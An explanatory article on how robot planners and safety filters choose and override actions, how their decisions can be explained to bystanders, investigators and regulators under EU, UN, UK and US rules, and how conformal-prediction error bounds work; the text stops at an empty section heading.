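# Explaining robot planning decisions to regulators and the public

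## How a robot chooses an action and how a safety filter overrides it

Explaining a robot's planning decisions means telling people why a machine that moves among them did one thing and not another. These machines include driverless cars, sidewalk delivery robots and legged robots. The people asking may be passengers, passers-by, crash investigators, or the regulators who decide whether the machine may operate. The subject draws on robotics, control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems), research into explainable artificial intelligence, and law. It has become more important in practice as the machines have multiplied. According to Fortune (2026), one Los Angeles company, Coco Robotics, runs roughly 1,000 delivery robots, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives that company's driverless total in its title.

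A robot's planner chooses its next actions or path. Many robots also have a safety filter, which checks each action the planner proposes and changes or replaces any that could lead to harm. Each change or replacement is called an intervention. Strawn and Sokol (2023) proposed in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* that the uncertainty estimates inside a safety filter could help explain what a robot does. How much these estimates can explain depends on how the planner and filter divide the work.

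Suppose a delivery robot stops a metre short of a pedestrian, who asks why it stopped. The pedestrian may want to know what the robot detected. An engineer asking the same thing usually wants to know which component issued the stop. Someone who saw the robot roll past another person a minute earlier wants to know what differed between the two cases. Strawn and Sokol, drawing on earlier work about accountability, list similar questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why two similar-looking cases ended differently.

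The question also comes up after real collisions. On 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter when he collided with a Serve Robotics robot. In ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter*, he said the robot kept blocking him, cut him off after he passed it, stopped, causing him to hit it, and then backed into him. Its movement "just seemed really intentional", he said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). According to the entertainment site Soap Central, the company said the robot had detected a pedestrian and gone into a fail-safe stop, and that it never reversed.

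### From sensors to motors

A robot chooses its actions through a chain of computations that repeats many times a second. Cameras, laser rangefinders and other sensors take measurements. Perception software uses them to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, and prediction software forecasts where moving things will go. The planner then produces a proposed action, which is what the robot would do if nothing overrode it. The safety filter passes the action or changes it, and a low-level controller converts the result into motor commands. The robot moves, and the next cycle starts from new measurements.

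Any part of the system can cause a robot to stop. The perception system may mistake a reflection for an obstacle, or the forecast may wrongly predict that the pedestrian will move into the robot's path. The planner may have learned to yield to people, the safety filter may have overridden a planner that was about to continue, or a wheel motor may have failed. These stops all look the same to a bystander. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robotics, makes the same point with the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may be out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and identifying the cause requires evidence from the separate components.

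Sometimes a robot makes a mistake because of a sensing failure that occurs before the planner or filter acts. In March 2026 a Serve robot struck a glass bus shelter in Chicago, and the company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. A planner cannot steer around a wall that is missing from the robot's estimate of its surroundings, and a filter that uses the same estimate cannot prevent the collision. As a crude remedy, the company changed the software so that robots slow down near bus shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

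### Separate modules or one learned model

Planning is itself several jobs. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide it for road vehicles into route planning (which streets to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning (the exact positions and speeds over the next few seconds). They write the last of these as an optimisation problem, which in simplified notation is:

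$$\min_{u}\ \Big[\, C_{\text{end}}(x_N) + \sum_{k<N} C(x_k,u_k) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k \in S_{\text{free}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the vehicle's state at step $k$ of $N$, $u_k$ the control applied, $f$ a model of how the vehicle moves, and $S_{\text{free}}$ the set of states without a collision. The cost $C$ of each step and the cost $C_{\text{end}}$ of the final state add up what the designers want to reduce, such as delay or harsh braking. Further constraints, omitted here, limit speed, steering and similar quantities. A planner of this type stops the vehicle because every trajectory that keeps moving either breaks a constraint or has a higher total cost, and an engineer can look up that reason.

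A learned planner instead acquires its behaviour from data, by imitating recorded driving or by trial and error guided by a reward. In a fully end-to-end planner, a single neural network turns camera images into a path or steering commands, with no labelled intermediate quantities that a person could read. Developers accept this because hand-written rules cannot cover every situation on a street. Hu and colleagues write that such planners are extremely hard to formally verify and debug. They report that field systems often use learning only for higher-level choices such as manoeuvres and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard.

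Some companies build something in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical codes and train together, as in an end-to-end system, but which also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory the model generates. Waymo has a commercial reason to praise this design, since rivals rely on single end-to-end systems, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's case against them. According to Turing Post, NVIDIA's Ali Kani has described a similar design that runs an end-to-end model beside a classical safety stack. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super also writes out reasoning along with each trajectory, though whether that text reflects what produced the path must be tested separately.

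A safety checker can also be hard to interpret. Waymo calls its validation layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning to help apply physical limits and traffic laws. An engineer can state which limit a trajectory would break, but how the layer reached that conclusion may be as hard to explain as anything in the planner.

### What every safety filter contains

Engineers have built safety filters in several traditions that share little vocabulary. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, showed that the designs share a three-part structure. A monitor tests whether the proposed action is safe. A fallback policy is a behavior known to keep the robot safe, such as braking. An intervention scheme determines what happens when an action fails the test. It may switch to the fallback or search for a safe action close to the proposed one.

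The monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. If it would, the robot can go ahead and keep the fallback in reserve. If it would not, the filter intervenes while the fallback still works. Waiting until the robot is in immediate danger may be too late. For example, a drone that is still clear of a wall but flying at it too fast to turn is already unsafe. If the robot starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the model of its motion and surroundings is accurate, repeating this test every cycle keeps the robot safe indefinitely, and it may never use the fallback.

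The simplest example in Hsu and colleagues is a robot with a brake in surroundings it has not yet mapped. In an illustration with invented numbers, the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, updates its command ten times a second and needs 0.75 metres to stop. With 0.95 metres of confirmed free space ahead, the planner proposes to keep going. The robot would travel 0.15 metres in the next cycle, leaving 0.80 metres, which is enough to stop in, so the monitor allows the action. On the following cycle, the same proposal would leave only 0.65 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the filter applies the brake. The robot stops with five centimetres of confirmed free space left.

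The proof that this works assumes static surroundings, where space confirmed as free stays free. On a sidewalk, a pedestrian can step into that space, so the filter needs either a forecast of what people will do or an assumption about the worst they could do. If it guards against every movement a crowd could conceivably make, it rejects every action and the robot stands still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

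Stopping is not always the right fallback. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four fallbacks for a robot that handles batteries. Holding still cut task success by 28 to 30 percentage points relative to retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. The other two fallbacks, which changed the proposed command as little as possible, raised the hazard rate by 9 to 33 percentage points relative to retreating and did not significantly improve task success. "It stopped because that was the safe thing to do" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because engineers chose stopping as the fallback before the robot met the pedestrian and could have chosen differently.

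### Three families of filter

Reachability analysis works out in advance every state from which the robot can still stay safe. The designer defines a margin $g(x)$, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, which turns negative when the robot has failed. A computer then works backwards in time:

$$V_k(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

where $u$ is the robot's action and $d$ a disturbance such as a gust or a slipping wheel. The value $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible while the disturbance does its worst. The filter passes any action that keeps $V$ at zero or above and otherwise substitutes the best escape. No correct filter can interfere less. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Neural networks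 can approximate $V$ for more complicated robots, at the loss of the guarantee. For someone seeking an explanation the output is also rather bare: a number fell below zero.

Control barrier functions give a smaller safe set but a smoother response. The designer finds a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the set, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall by the rule $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Of the actions that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's proposal. For example, let $h$ be the distance in metres to a standing pedestrian minus a one-metre keep-out zone, let the command be the robot's speed, and let $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. At three metres $h$ is 2, so the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the planner proposes 1.5, the filter sends 1.0, and the limit tightens as the robot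 gets closer. Here the filter's calculation shows which constraint changed the command and by how much. Finding a valid $h$ is hard, and there is no general method for it.

A basic predictive filter simulates the robot taking the proposed action and then the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state where it can safely remain, such as standing still. Other versions search for a new plan when the proposed one fails. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter for walking robots, simulates the planned sequence of footholds and leaves it unchanged if it breaks no constraint. Otherwise it searches for an alternative sequence, executes the first step and starts over. Predictive filters scale to complicated robots better than the exact reachability computation does. They include the filter that Strawn and Sokol discuss, which puts error bounds around forecasts of where pedestrians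 will walk. When a predictive filter rejects an action, it produces a simulated future in which something goes wrong at a particular place and time. If the simulation was right, this is fairly close to what most people would accept as a reason.

### What counts as an explanation

Strawn and Sokol note that researchers in different disciplines pursue their own versions of explainable AI, and the terminology has become inconsistent. Four terms therefore need definitions.

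An explanation answers a "why" question for a particular audience by identifying the factors that made the difference. A planner or filter is interpretable to the extent that a person inspecting it can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. The trajectory optimiser above is quite interpretable, while an image-to-path network is much less so. Transparency is how much outsiders can find out about how developers built, trained and tested the system and what they assumed. A system can easily be transparent without being interpretable, or interpretable without being transparent. For example, a company can publish every parameter of a network that nobody can follow, or keep a readable set of rules secret.

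Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what caused the action. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, "The robot stopped because it detected you" will satisfy most pedestrians, but it is false if glare on wet paving triggered the brake. Investigators need explanations that are both plausible and faithful, and Strawn and Sokol link the US National Transportation Safety Board's call for better event recording to explanations that are "plausible and faithful". Even a faithful explanation is inadequate if it omits most of what mattered.

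Explaining one decision is different from explaining the whole system. Waymo's description of its architecture explains how its cars choose actions in general, but not why one of them braked at a particular corner. A log of that braking cannot show how often the cars brake for no reason. Companies' public statements tend to mix the two kinds of explanation or give neither in full. When a cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk in 2026, the company said that a deployment error had made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). That statement identifies the event but does not explain why the robots' planners converged on the same stretch of sidewalk, or whether they would do it again.

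### Explaining a refusal and explaining a proposal

A safety filter's records can show why the filter refused an action, but not why the planner proposed it. The filter uses nothing from the planner except the proposed action, which is why the guarantee that Hsu and colleagues prove holds for every possible planner. If two planners propose the same action, such as driving at a pedestrian, in the same state, the filter responds the same way, even if their reasons are entirely different or neither has a reason anyone could state.

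*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person acted as the planner, steering a robot arm that held an open bag of Skittles. When the operator tried to pull the bag up sharply by its base, the filter overrode the motion before the Skittles spilled. When the operator moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the movement. The filter had no information about what the operator wanted, so a complete log of its calculations would explain each override but not why the operator was moving the bag.

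The company's explanation of the West Hollywood collision was of the first kind. If the robot did stop because it detected a pedestrian, that explains the fail-safe stop but not how the robot came to be in front of Chaney's scooter. Chaney also complained that it had blocked him and cut across his path before stopping, and somebody would have to examine the planner to explain those movements.

In principle the planner proposes actions and the filter refuses unsafe ones, but in practice their roles are harder to separate. With a barrier function, the executed action combines the planner's proposal with the filter's correction. In the example above, the planner chose to head towards the pedestrian and the filter set the limit of 1 metre per second. A cautious action may also come from the planner alone. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*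 (2026) studied learned planners that keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is poor. The planners had developed manoeuvres that resolved conflicts over several steps, and a filter that looked only one step ahead disrupted these manoeuvres. At the filter's most aggressive setting, the rate of near mid-air collisions rose back towards the baseline. If such a drone holds back, a filter log with no intervention shows only that the filter allowed the action.

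Training can link the two components even more closely. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learned their task with the same filter they would later use in operation, and so learned strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Such a robot may keep its distance from people because approaching them triggered the filter during training. The filter then influences the robot's behaviour even on days when it never intervenes, and the records for those days would not show that influence.

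An override can also affect what the planner proposes next. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) deals with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into actions. When a filter pushes a robot off its planner's course, the robot can end up in situations that were rare in the planner's training data, where its next proposals are less reliable. A correct override may therefore cause a strange swerve moments later, and an explanation that covers only the swerve will miss the cause.

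## What regulators, investigators and the public need an explanation to show

How far back an explanation has to go depends on who wants it. An answer that satisfies a pedestrian may leave out an earlier override that a crash investigator needs to know about. A regulator deciding whether a company may sell a thousand robots would need more than a complete account of one event.

### Who asks, and what they need

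Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, divide the people who need explanations of automated vehicles into end-users, developers and technicians, and a third group that includes regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. Their end-users include people outside the vehicle, with a separate entry for pedestrians with reduced mobility. Mark Chaney, the scooter rider in the West Hollywood collision, would belong in that entry. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, writes that developers mostly need to understand the whole model so they can predict and correct its mistakes, while users and accident investigators need explanations of individual decisions.

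People also use explanations for different purposes. A type-approval body decides before sale whether a vehicle design meets the rules, so it needs a general account of the design and evidence that it works. A market regulator steps in when a product already on sale looks dangerous, and has to find out whether the fault affects one machine or every machine with the same software. Crash investigators usually want to prevent similar crashes, so they need to trace the event back through the filter, planner and sensors. Courts assign responsibility, sometimes years later, using whatever data the company kept.

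Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, so to pay the victim it only has to establish what was driving. It can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, but for that it needs to know the cause. Omeiza and Kunze cite a proposal by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz to settle fault with mathematical models. Such a model uses quantities such as distance and speed, so an insurer could apply it without learning why the planner chose the car's actions.

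Staff who supervise a fleet remotely need to know within seconds whether a stopped robot can safely move again. Passengers and bystanders need a short explanation that assumes no knowledge of the software.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He called this a radical proposition, and nearly ten years later few laws require it.

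### The EU's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, about the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not a robot braking on a sidewalk.

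AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 also does not apply where people already have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. That right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have comparably serious effects on someone. Someone in Chaney's position in Europe would have to persuade a court that a robot's swerve was such a decision, and that argument seems unlikely to succeed.

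The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the classification of systems as high-risk, and the main duties that follow from it, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those duties include automatic logging and giving deployers enough information to interpret the system's output. Article 86 already applies, but it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules also apply.

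The more important change for robots was that the European Union moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, where motor vehicles already were. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, and the logging and transparency duties are not among them. The laws for each sector are supposed to impose those duties instead. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules and have them apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's provisions on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. For motor vehicles, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new approval rules, and it has no deadline.

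In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to the gap this leaves. They imagine a warehouse forklift with an AI system that should trigger the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the system fails to recognise the person and the brake never engages. Afterwards the driver has no record to establish whether the sensors, the training data or something else caused the failure. The case is hypothetical and they use it to argue against the amendment, but it describes well what a worker would need.

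They also worry that the definition of "safety component", on which the high-risk classification depends, could be narrowed further. In the amended Act, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A safety filter qualifies on the first ground. A planner's purpose is to get the robot to its destination, so it can qualify only on the second. A manufacturer might argue that a planner's failure endangers nobody because the filter would block any dangerous proposal. If authorities accepted that argument, the logging duties could cover the filter, whose decisions are comparatively easy to interpret, but not the planner.

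### "What it is going to do and why"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, comes closest of these laws to requiring robots to give reasons. On 20 January 2027, it replaces a directive from 2006. The requirement appears in a list of ergonomic principles and covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including "what it is going to do and why".

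The clause is narrow. It protects operators, which excludes pedestrians, and it concerns planned actions, so it does not oblige anyone to explain a movement after the fact. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so a company whose neural network stops learning before sale might argue that the clause does not apply to it. The clause also does not require the stated reason to be the real one, so a plausible explanation would apparently be enough if operators could understand it.

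The Regulation's recording rules are more concrete. The same machines must be able to record data on how their safety software made its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But the recordings are only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the Regulation. The rule gives an injured person no access to them. A separate log, available for five years, covers versions of the safety software and any "intervention", which seems to mean someone altering the machine's software. The log may therefore not record when a safety filter overrode the planner.

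If an autonomous mobile machine has a supervisory function, the remote supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, along with alerts about dangerous situations. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is off. The supervisor can therefore see what the machine is doing, but not necessarily why.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law. That law defines a motor vehicle as a vehicle that can exceed 25 kilometres per hour, so the Machinery Regulation would probably cover most sidewalk delivery robots but not driverless taxis.

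For people who have already been hurt, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, may matter more than any of this. It treats software as a product, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep decision records even where no safety regulator requires them.

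### Approving a driverless vehicle

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle designs before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. Each country has to implement the other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, through its own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

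The new rules centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also run a safety management system and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Their evidence must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Sidley notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance figures. An approval body therefore assesses the manufacturer's reasoning about the whole system. The published summaries mention no duty to explain individual manoeuvres.

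According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences once vehicles are on the road, and each vehicle must carry a system that can store safety-relevant data about its driving. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs set the recording window for images at seven seconds before and after an event. This footage can show what was in front of the car but not which manoeuvres the planner considered, and it would not include an override eight seconds before the collision.

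The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. They also combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with data recording on the vehicle.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has similar aims but focuses more on what happens after an incident. To gain authorisation, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. One company becomes answerable for how the authorised vehicle drives, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

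An early UK Law Commission consultation paper, quoted by Omeiza and Kunze, included advice from the National Physical Laboratory that decisions by automated systems "must be explainable". The laboratory also wanted key data stored before, during and after an accident. The Act has provisions on information and investigation but no general duty to explain a vehicle's decisions.

### The Cybercab query

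In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards and does not approve designs before sale. Since 2021 the agency has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and the June 2025 version of that order set a five-day deadline for the most serious crashes. Each report includes a written narrative of the crash, which the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. A separate federal rule specifies what an event data recorder must store if a carmaker fits one, such as speed and braking before impact. The rule does not require the recorder to store the manoeuvres that the driving software considered and rejected.

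On 3 September 2026 Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. The investigation is an Audit Query covering about 1,000 vehicles, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, and how far it depended on Tesla's own conclusion that certain safety standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

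NHTSA's questions in this query are about paperwork and engineering judgement, so even a faithful account of why a Cybercab braked at a particular junction would not answer them. The agency wants the reasons behind decisions made by Tesla's staff, such as whether a standard written for cars with brake pedals applies to a car without one. Staff can write down their reasons when they make such decisions, and a regulator can then demand the documents.

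*U.S. Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026), an Associated Press story published by BNN Bloomberg, mentions another federal investigation of Tesla, into the role of its driving software in several crashes in conditions such as fog and sun glare. To determine what the software did in those crashes, investigators need data from the vehicles and some way of interpreting it, since a certification file is unlikely to show this.

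US guidance may move towards safety cases. In October 2026 NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN working group on automated driving with a list of possible chapters, including the safety case, post-crash behaviour, and data capture and reporting (reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). None of the chapter titles is about explaining decisions.

### A voluntary standard for transparency

Winfield's 2017 article described the aims of a project at the IEEE, an engineering association, to define measurable levels of transparency. The finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, the wider public, certifiers and accident investigators. At the middle of the scale for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At higher levels, the user can also ask what it would do in another situation.

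The standard defines transparency as giving people honest information that is relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour and meaningful to them. This definition is closer to faithfulness than anything in the Machinery Regulation. But compliance is voluntary, so the standard matters only where a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it. Winfield wanted to go further for investigators, and argued that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without the equivalent of a flight recorder.

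| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Reason for a single decision | Recorded data | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028, and reach robots and cars only through other laws | Yes, but not for robot manoeuvres | Logs | No, but requires risk management and technical documentation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | For operators, about planned actions | Safety-decision data for one year | No, but requires a risk assessment |
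| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Take effect in January 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Full scheme due in late 2027 | No | Companies must share information | Authorisation against safety principles |
| US self-certification with NHTSA investigations | In force | Only if an investigation requires it | Crash reports and any recorder data | No |
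| IEEE 7001 | Published, voluntary | At middle and higher levels for users | At higher levels for investigators | No, but certifiers receive evidence |

A person hit by a delivery robot in December 2026 therefore has no general right to an explanation from the company in any of these places. A court, or an investigator with the power to demand documents, may be able to get one if the company kept the data.

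### Are reasons needed if the safety record is good?

There is a serious argument against requiring explanations. Driving examiners judge learners by how they drive, without inspecting their brains. If a fleet of driverless cars crashes less often than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until every manoeuvre has a readable reason would lead to avoidable deaths. The requirement could also lead developers to choose less capable planners. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, write that systems built on explicit symbols are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning typically scales better. A fluent but false explanation might be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

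The UN rules partly adopt this position, since they let a manufacturer gain approval with a safety case and monitoring. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety cases and monitoring than earlier rules did.

One difficulty is that crash statistics accumulate slowly. Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death. If its true death rate per mile is $r$, the probability of such a clean record is about $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

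$$e^{-rn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million vehicle miles. To show that its death rate is below one per 100 million, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, and few other companies come close. Injuries and minor collisions are far more common, so evidence about them accumulates much faster. After a major software update, though, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. The Cybercab had no commercial record when NHTSA opened its query.

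The average can also improve while a small group is hit more often. In an invented example, wheelchair and scooter users make up 1% of the pedestrians a fleet meets, and human drivers hit them at the same rate as other pedestrians. The fleet halves the collision rate for other pedestrians and doubles it for this group. Collisions still fall by 48.5% overall, and the company can truthfully advertise the improvement. Someone would have to break the figures down by group to find the problem, then explain individual cases to learn why it happens.

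A safety case helps here because it sets out why the developer expects the system to be safe before it has travelled many miles, but it is only as good as its assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot designed to grasp debris in space. Some requirements had appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical rig revealed problems with them. For a sidewalk robot, the first sign of a bad assumption may be one odd stop, and an engineer who cannot explain it may dismiss it as noise.

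In all of these arguments, explanations serve as evidence about safety. Omeiza and Kunze also connect them with accountability, meaning that someone can be called on to answer for an action. Chaney could not learn from a fleet-wide collision rate, however low, why a robot kept getting in his way, and a court could not learn from it whether the manufacturer was at fault.

The two sides are partly arguing about different stages. Before approval, a regulator who has a good safety case and test results would learn little more from a reason for every manoeuvre. After someone has been hurt, statistics cannot replace an account of what happened. Because nobody knows in advance which manoeuvre will end in a collision, the robot has to record the data for that account continuously.

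### Six questions for an explanation

None of the rules above lists everything an explanation of a robot's decision should contain. The following six questions are a synthesis of what the different parties need, and no regulator has endorsed them as a set. A crash investigator needs answers to all six, though the first two may be enough for a bystander.

1. *What did the robot perceive and predict?* The answer should give the objects the robot had detected and where it expected them to go. After the West Hollywood collision, Serve Robotics said that its robot had detected a pedestrian. That leaves open whether the robot had identified a person on a mobility scooter and whether it expected him to keep moving.

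2. *Which component decided?* The planner may have chosen the action, the safety filter may have imposed it, or a remote operator or a fault may have been responsible. Ståhl and Romani's forklift driver would need to know this first, because it determines whom to ask next.

3. *Which alternative was rejected, and on what ground?* A robot that stops in someone's path could perhaps have pulled aside or waited further back. A filter can often identify the constraint that ruled out the planner's proposal. A learned planner may never have compared alternatives at all, in which case an honest explanation has to admit it.

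4. *How uncertain was the robot?* A robot may stop for a clearly detected pedestrian or because its sensors returned something unrecognisable, and the two cases call for different repairs. Strawn and Sokol's proposal to use the uncertainty estimates inside a safety filter bears most directly on this question.

5. *Did the stated reason cause the action?* Omeiza and Kunze report that researchers can test this, for instance by altering the inputs and observing whether the behaviour changes. In work on automated driving, however, researchers have mostly evaluated explanations by asking people about them. Such studies can show that people find an explanation clear or trustworthy, even if it is false.

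6. *Did the assumptions behind any guarantee hold?* A filter's guarantee may depend on accurate sensing, working brakes and pedestrians who move roughly as forecast. If someone gets hurt anyway, the explanation should identify which assumption failed or state that the guarantee never covered the event. In the Chicago bus shelter collision, the assumption that failed was accurate sensing.

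## Deriving a reason from the filter's error bounds

Some safety filters already calculate how wrong a robot's forecasts of pedestrians' movements are likely to be, in order to decide how much room to leave. Strawn and Sokol built their proposal on one such filter, from *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* by Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), who tested it in simulation. An explanation that uses the filter's numbers can be quite precise, but some of them are less informative than they seem.

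### How past errors become a bound

The filter relies on conformal prediction, a method that uses past prediction errors to set an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer has recordings of $n$ people walking that were not used to train the forecasting software. These recordings are the calibration data. The engineer runs the software on the beginning of each recording and measures the distance between the position it forecasts for one second later and the person's actual position at that time. The engineer then sorts these distances from smallest to largest.

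Now the robot meets someone new. If this person's walk comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list, from below the smallest old error to above the largest. The chance that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest old error is therefore $k/(n+1)$, ignoring ties. For a bound that fails with probability at most $\bar\delta$, the engineer takes the error with rank

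$$p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\bar\delta)\rceil$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The engineer also adds an infinite value to the end of the list. If the formula gives rank $n+1$, the data are too few for a finite bound.

This argument works for both good and bad forecasting software, because bad software gets a larger bound. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it does need the old and new walks to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities.

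A robot makes many forecasts on one trip, and any of them can fail. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, dealt with this by allowing each time step a failure probability of only $\delta/T$. Over $T$ steps the chances then add up to at most $\delta$, and the rank becomes

$$p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta/T)\rceil$$

$T$ is the number of time steps in the robot's whole run, not the number of steps the software forecasts ahead, which both papers call $H$. In the simulation by Strawn and colleagues, the robot planned ten times a second and an average run lasted about eight seconds, so $T$ was 80, while $H$ was 7.

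Dividing $\delta$ by $T$ ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one-step-ahead forecast stays within its bound for the whole run, but it does not ensure this for forecasts at all distances together. A run of 80 steps with seven forecasts per step produces 560 forecasts, and at $\delta=0.01$ their failure chances can add up to 7%.

### How the filter uses the bound

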